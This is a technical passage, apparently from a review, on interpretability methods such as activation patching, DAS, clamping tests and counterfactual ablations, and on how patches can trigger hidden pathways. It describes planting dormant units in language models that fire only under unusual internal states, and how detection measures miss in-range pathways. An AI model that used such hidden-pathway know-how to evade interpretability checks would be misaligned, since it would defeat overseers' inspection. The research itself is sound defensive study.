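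u1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

u3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The score is the sum of the three, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | (a, b, c, d) | u1 | u2 | u3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
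| Second A state | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B state | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B state | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifted states are classified as A. But the first is only because of u3, which is 0 in all four natural states, so its change of class gives no information about how the network recognises A.

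Grant and colleagues point out that moving the shifted state to the nearest mixture of natural A states removes the effect. That mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states, and its score is 0. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second shifted state moves to the same average and also loses its effect, although it had used only u1, which is active in a natural A state. The average of two A states is not an A state for this network, so forcing a state towards the natural ones can itself produce an unnatural state.

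A hidden pathway can also affect the output only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a context value t. When u3 is 0, the output is C only if t is above 1.25. After the shift, u3 is 0.5 and the threshold falls to 0.75. A researcher who tested the patch only at t = 0 would see the output change from B to A, as hoped, but at t = 1 the same patch would produce C. No one can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention diverges and trying it in several contexts.

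### Training swaps to stay close to natural states

Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by adding a penalty to the training of DAS. For each swap, they average natural states that already have the variable values the swapped state should have. If h is the swapped state and h* is this average, the penalty is

L = ½·‖h − h*‖² − ½·cos(h, h*)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. Training minimises ε·L plus the usual DAS loss, so ε controls how strongly the penalty counts.

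In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε brought the swapped states closer to the natural ones without reducing the share of swaps that gave the expected answer. In a small artificial task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues replaced the usual loss with the penalty, applied only to the directions that carried the variables. This reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy was above 99% with either loss. Directions found with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training.

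The penalty reduces every kind of divergence, harmless or not, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. The penalty also depends on the hypothesis correctly identifying which natural states share a variable's value. Its target is an average of states, and the network in the worked example did not classify that average as A.

They left open how to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score answers during the training of language models, tries to do this. It measures how far a patched activation lies from ordinary ones using the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a step as larger in directions where natural activations vary little. The library labels a distant patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. But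 patching a real cause also has a large effect, and a patch with a small effect in one context may have a large effect in another.

### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

Nobody knows which successful patches in an ordinary language model use the wrong mechanism, so a warning sign meant to detect them can't be tested there. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways themselves. They ran 1,405,500 interventions on GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

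The three-unit network, y = 2·h1 + max(h2, h3), shows how planting works. Suppose again that every input turns the three units either all on or all off. Then h2 − h1 is always 0, and a new unit

p = max(0, h2 − h1 − 0.5)

never activates. Adding 4·p to the output changes nothing on these inputs. Now copy h2 = 1 from an "on" input into a run on an "off" input. The state becomes (0, 1, 0), p becomes 0.5, and y is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The network outputs class A, as it does on "on" inputs, so the patch seems to show that h2 alone determines the class. Without p, y would be 1 and the class would stay B.

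Liu and Chen planted 24 such units at a time, two or four layers after the place where they intervened. Each unit responds to one direction u in the input x of a feedforward block:

activation = max(0, u·x − b)

The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit stays at 0 on all of them. Half of the directions are ones in which natural activations vary a lot, and a patch can trigger those units by going too far in a normal direction. The other half are directions in which natural activations hardly vary, as with the dormant neuron q. Once triggered, the units affect the answer in one of four ways:

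- They write directly to the output.
- They push one existing neuron.
- They push 64 existing neurons.
- They push 128 existing neurons but never move any of them outside its natural range.

The last kind is the hardest to detect because only the combination of values is unusual. If two neurons are always both 0 or both 1, the state (1, 0) never occurs naturally, but neither value is unusual on its own.

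The models had to choose "are" or "is" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". The score is the logit difference (LD) between the two answers. Because Liu and Chen can switch the planted pathways off, they know the right label for every intervention. They call an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the intended answer with the pathways on but not with them off, and pathway-dominated if the pathways supply more than half of its logit difference.

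### A clamping test for hidden pathways

Liu and Chen propose a test that does not need to know where the pathways are. They first record the range of each later feedforward neuron on ordinary prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the patched run while holding every such neuron within its range, one layer after another, and calculate

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) · (LD − LD_clamped)) / median of |LD| on ordinary prompts

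Hidden-pathway contribution (HPC) measures how much of the decision disappears when the later neurons can only take values they normally take with that answer.

In the three-unit example, the logit difference is y − 2, which is 1 after the patch. On ordinary A inputs, p is always 0, so clamping sets it to 0 and lowers the logit difference to −1, a drop of 2. Ordinary inputs have logit differences of 1 and −2 in equal numbers, so the median size is 1.5. HPC is 2/1.5, or about 1.33, which means clamping p lowers the patched logit difference by more than a typical margin.

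Liu and Chen compared HPC with several measures of how unusual the patched state is at the intervention site. One is the distance to the nearest natural state. Another, local PCA, is the distance to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural states. A method from Grant and colleagues takes the unnatural part of the patched state, adds it to the states from ordinary prompts, and records the largest change in the answer.

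They scored each measure by AUROC (also called AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen genuine success, so 0.5 again means guessing. The table gives the range across all models and both tasks.

| Measure | Planted pathway visible in single neurons | Each neuron stays in range |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour or local PCA | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
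| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Adding the unnatural part to other runs | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after projection to nearby natural activations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the pronoun task, nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances did worse than chance at distinguishing wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones, for every model and every kind of pathway. The wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural states. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push is enough to trigger a pathway that supports the intended answer, while changing the answer through the normal mechanism often takes a larger one. Reversing how the distances are interpreted would not fix this, because they did slightly better than chance on the verb task in the largest Pythia model.

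Distance measures are better at finding pathway-dominated interventions when the comparison includes failed interventions. Nearest-neighbour distance then scored between 0.53 and 0.84, so it can give some warning about interventions in general, but not about the successful ones that researchers would cite as evidence. The Mahalanobis distance, which *reward-lens* uses, was too inconsistent across models to rely on.

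The high scores for clamping call for some caution. Holding a planted unit at 0 is almost the same as switching it off, which is how Liu and Chen defined the correct label. For this reason, they describe the pathways that write directly to the output as a sanity check. The scores of 0.82 to 1.00 are also averages over separate experimental set-ups. When they pooled GPT-2's pronoun results after ranking the scores within each set-up, clamping scored only 0.68 to 0.77 on the visible pathways. Rerunning one set-up on a different graphics card lowered its score from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66.

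The in-range pathways better show what the test might miss in practice. Moving the later activations towards nearby natural ones before clamping helped in several cases, but the score on Qwen's pronoun task was still only 0.48.

### Trained directions find the shortcut

Nothing in DAS favors the route the model normally uses. Liu and Chen trained it on models that contained planted pathways. They also trained a restricted version that could not use the 32 directions of greatest natural variation or the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. If the real signal lies in the excluded directions, the restricted version can succeed only by another route.

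The table covers the three kinds of pathway visible in single neurons. "Through pathways" means the share of successes that were pathway-dominated.

| Model | Pronouns: through pathways | Verbs: through pathways | Pronouns, restricted: success rate | Pronouns, restricted: through pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% | 12–26% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 16–20% | 76–89% |
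| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 14–18% | 92–98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | 8–10% | about 100% |

On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of ordinary DAS's successes therefore came mainly from the planted pathways. DAS used them less on the verb task, where the natural signal is stronger. Liu and Chen had calibrated the pathways to have large effects, so these figures show what an optimiser does when a strong shortcut is available. They do not estimate how often real models contain such shortcuts.

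Training DAS on a clean model reduced the problem but did not remove it. Liu and Chen used DAS to find directions before they planted any pathways, then applied those directions at up to four times the usual strength. In the Pythia models and Qwen, 31% to 63% of the pronoun successes were still pathway-dominated when the visible pathways were present, so scaling up a correct direction can be enough to trigger the wrong mechanism.

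In GPT-2, DAS was also trained with a penalty for moving the later feedforward activations away from natural ones. On the pronoun task with visible pathways, the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%, but the share of pathway-dominated successes fell from almost all of them to under 5%. That is a good trade for anyone who wants to explain the model. The penalty did not rescue restricted DAS, whose remaining successes were still 92% to 100% pathway-dominated, because training that cannot reach the real signal can succeed only through the shortcut.

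### What the test found in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also ran the clamping test on the four models without planted pathways, and added the indirect-object task for three of them. They treated an HPC above 1 as the warning sign because it means unusual activity supplied more than a typical margin. For every model and task, at most 0.8% of successful full patches, average-difference patches and ordinary DAS swaps had an HPC above 1, and none did in Qwen2.5-7B.

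As a further check, restricted DAS was run excluding only the direction of greatest variation and the usual DAS direction. It succeeded on 24% to 33% of attempts in Pythia-6.9B, and none of the 2,232 successes showed the warning sign. This supports Wu and colleagues' argument in the earlier dispute that a real signal can extend beyond a few main directions, so success outside the expected directions does not prove an illusion.

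Liu and Chen tested how much a negative result means by applying the same threshold to models with planted pathways. It detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within it. The results for unmodified models are therefore good evidence against pathways that push single neurons out of range on these tasks, but almost no evidence about pathways that keep every neuron in range. The test can also miss pathways that run through attention or other positions, because it clamps only feedforward neurons at the last token.

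The exception was restricted DAS in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B. On the verb task, the warning sign appeared in 49 of its 154 successes when the exclusion covered one main direction, and in 47 of 155 when it covered four. On the pronoun task, it appeared in 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All came from interventions at the last token, in layer 20 of 28. Full patches and average-difference patches at the same token and layer produced none, and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808 successes.

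The flagged cases involved neurons that are active on ordinary prompts but that the swap had pushed beyond their usual range. None depended on normally silent neurons. Liu and Chen have no true labels for an unmodified model, so they call these cases candidates. Clamping can also overstate how much a decision depends on unusual activity, since later layers may respond to the clamping itself, as in self-repair. Restricted DAS succeeded on only 6% of verb attempts in Qwen, so the warning applies to a small set of unusual successes and not to the standard methods.

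### Changing the input to reach the state

If the trouble comes from states that no input can produce, one remedy is Bleher's coherent counterfactual ablations, which gradually change the input until the chosen neurons are off. The resulting state satisfies all of the network's equations, which rules out states such as (0, 1) in the two-neuron example.

Many input changes could turn a neuron off, so the method picks the smallest one at each step. Let J contain the rates at which the chosen neurons' activations respond to each part of the input, and let u be a step that lowers all the active ones equally. The input then moves in the direction

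v = J⁺·u

where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest input change that produces u. If no change can produce u exactly, it gives the one that comes closest.

One of Bleher's test networks classifies points in the plane by quadrant. In its first layer, n1 is max(0, x), n4 is max(0, y), and two other neurons are max(0, -x) and max(0, -y). A second-layer neuron, n5, equals x + y in the upper right quadrant and is the output for that class. At the point (2, 1), n1 is 2, n4 is 1 and n5 is 3.

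Setting n5 directly to 0 leaves the other internal neurons as they were. The neuron for the lower right quadrant, already weakly active at 0.75, now has the largest output, so the network assigns the point to that quadrant. No input can produce this state, since n1 = 2 and n4 = 1 imply n5 = 3. Bleher's method instead moves the point down and to the left until n5 reaches 0, at about (0.61, −0.49). As the point moves, n1 falls to 0.61, n4 falls to 0, and the neuron for the lower right quadrant rises to about 1.10. The network again assigns the point to the lower right quadrant, this time correctly, because the point is now there.

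The drawback is that the researcher no longer changes one unit alone. Bleher's method links n5 to n1 and n4 because n1 and n4 fall when n5 does, although the network has no connection from n5 back to either. In each quadrant of this network, four of the ten links the method found point backwards like this. These links correctly show that n5 cannot switch off in this network unless its inputs change, but they don't mean that n5 affects those inputs.

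The loss is easy to see in the three-unit network when every input turns the units either all on or all off. Any input that switches off h2 also switches off h1 and h3, so y falls from 3 to 0. The same happens for h1 and h3, so all three units get an importance of 3 and tie, as they did when ranked by correlation. A direct intervention could at least distinguish h1 from the other two.

If some inputs do change the units separately, the method can isolate them better. For example, moving the point (2, 1) to the left switches off n1 without affecting n4. For connections that run directly from one layer to the next, the method's results also largely match those of established circuit-finding methods. In 26 of 32 comparisons, those methods kept every such connection that Bleher's method had found.

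For some combinations, this method finds no suitable input even when one exists. In another of Bleher's networks, two neurons have activations a and 2 − a on some inputs, so lowering one raises the other. When used to switch off both neurons, the method leaves the input unchanged. It follows local slopes, so it doesn't reach the point (−2, −1), where both are off.

A state that some input can produce may still be unnatural. Bleher allows any point in the input space, which is reasonable for a network trained on a whole region of the plane. For an image network, however, the smallest change to the input that turns a neuron off may be an imperceptible pattern like the ones attackers use, and such a pattern can activate an unusual route just as a patch can. Requiring states to be reachable therefore excludes impossible ones but does not guarantee that the network is working as it normally does.

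Bleher has tested the method only on networks with seven or eight internal neurons. Randomly initialised networks sometimes produced more links than trained ones, so a large number of links is not evidence of a learned mechanism. The method is also difficult to apply to language models, because moving smoothly between two word embeddings would pass through inputs that no sentence contains. The closest equivalent is to find a real prompt on which the unit is inactive, but any other difference from the original prompt can also affect the answer.
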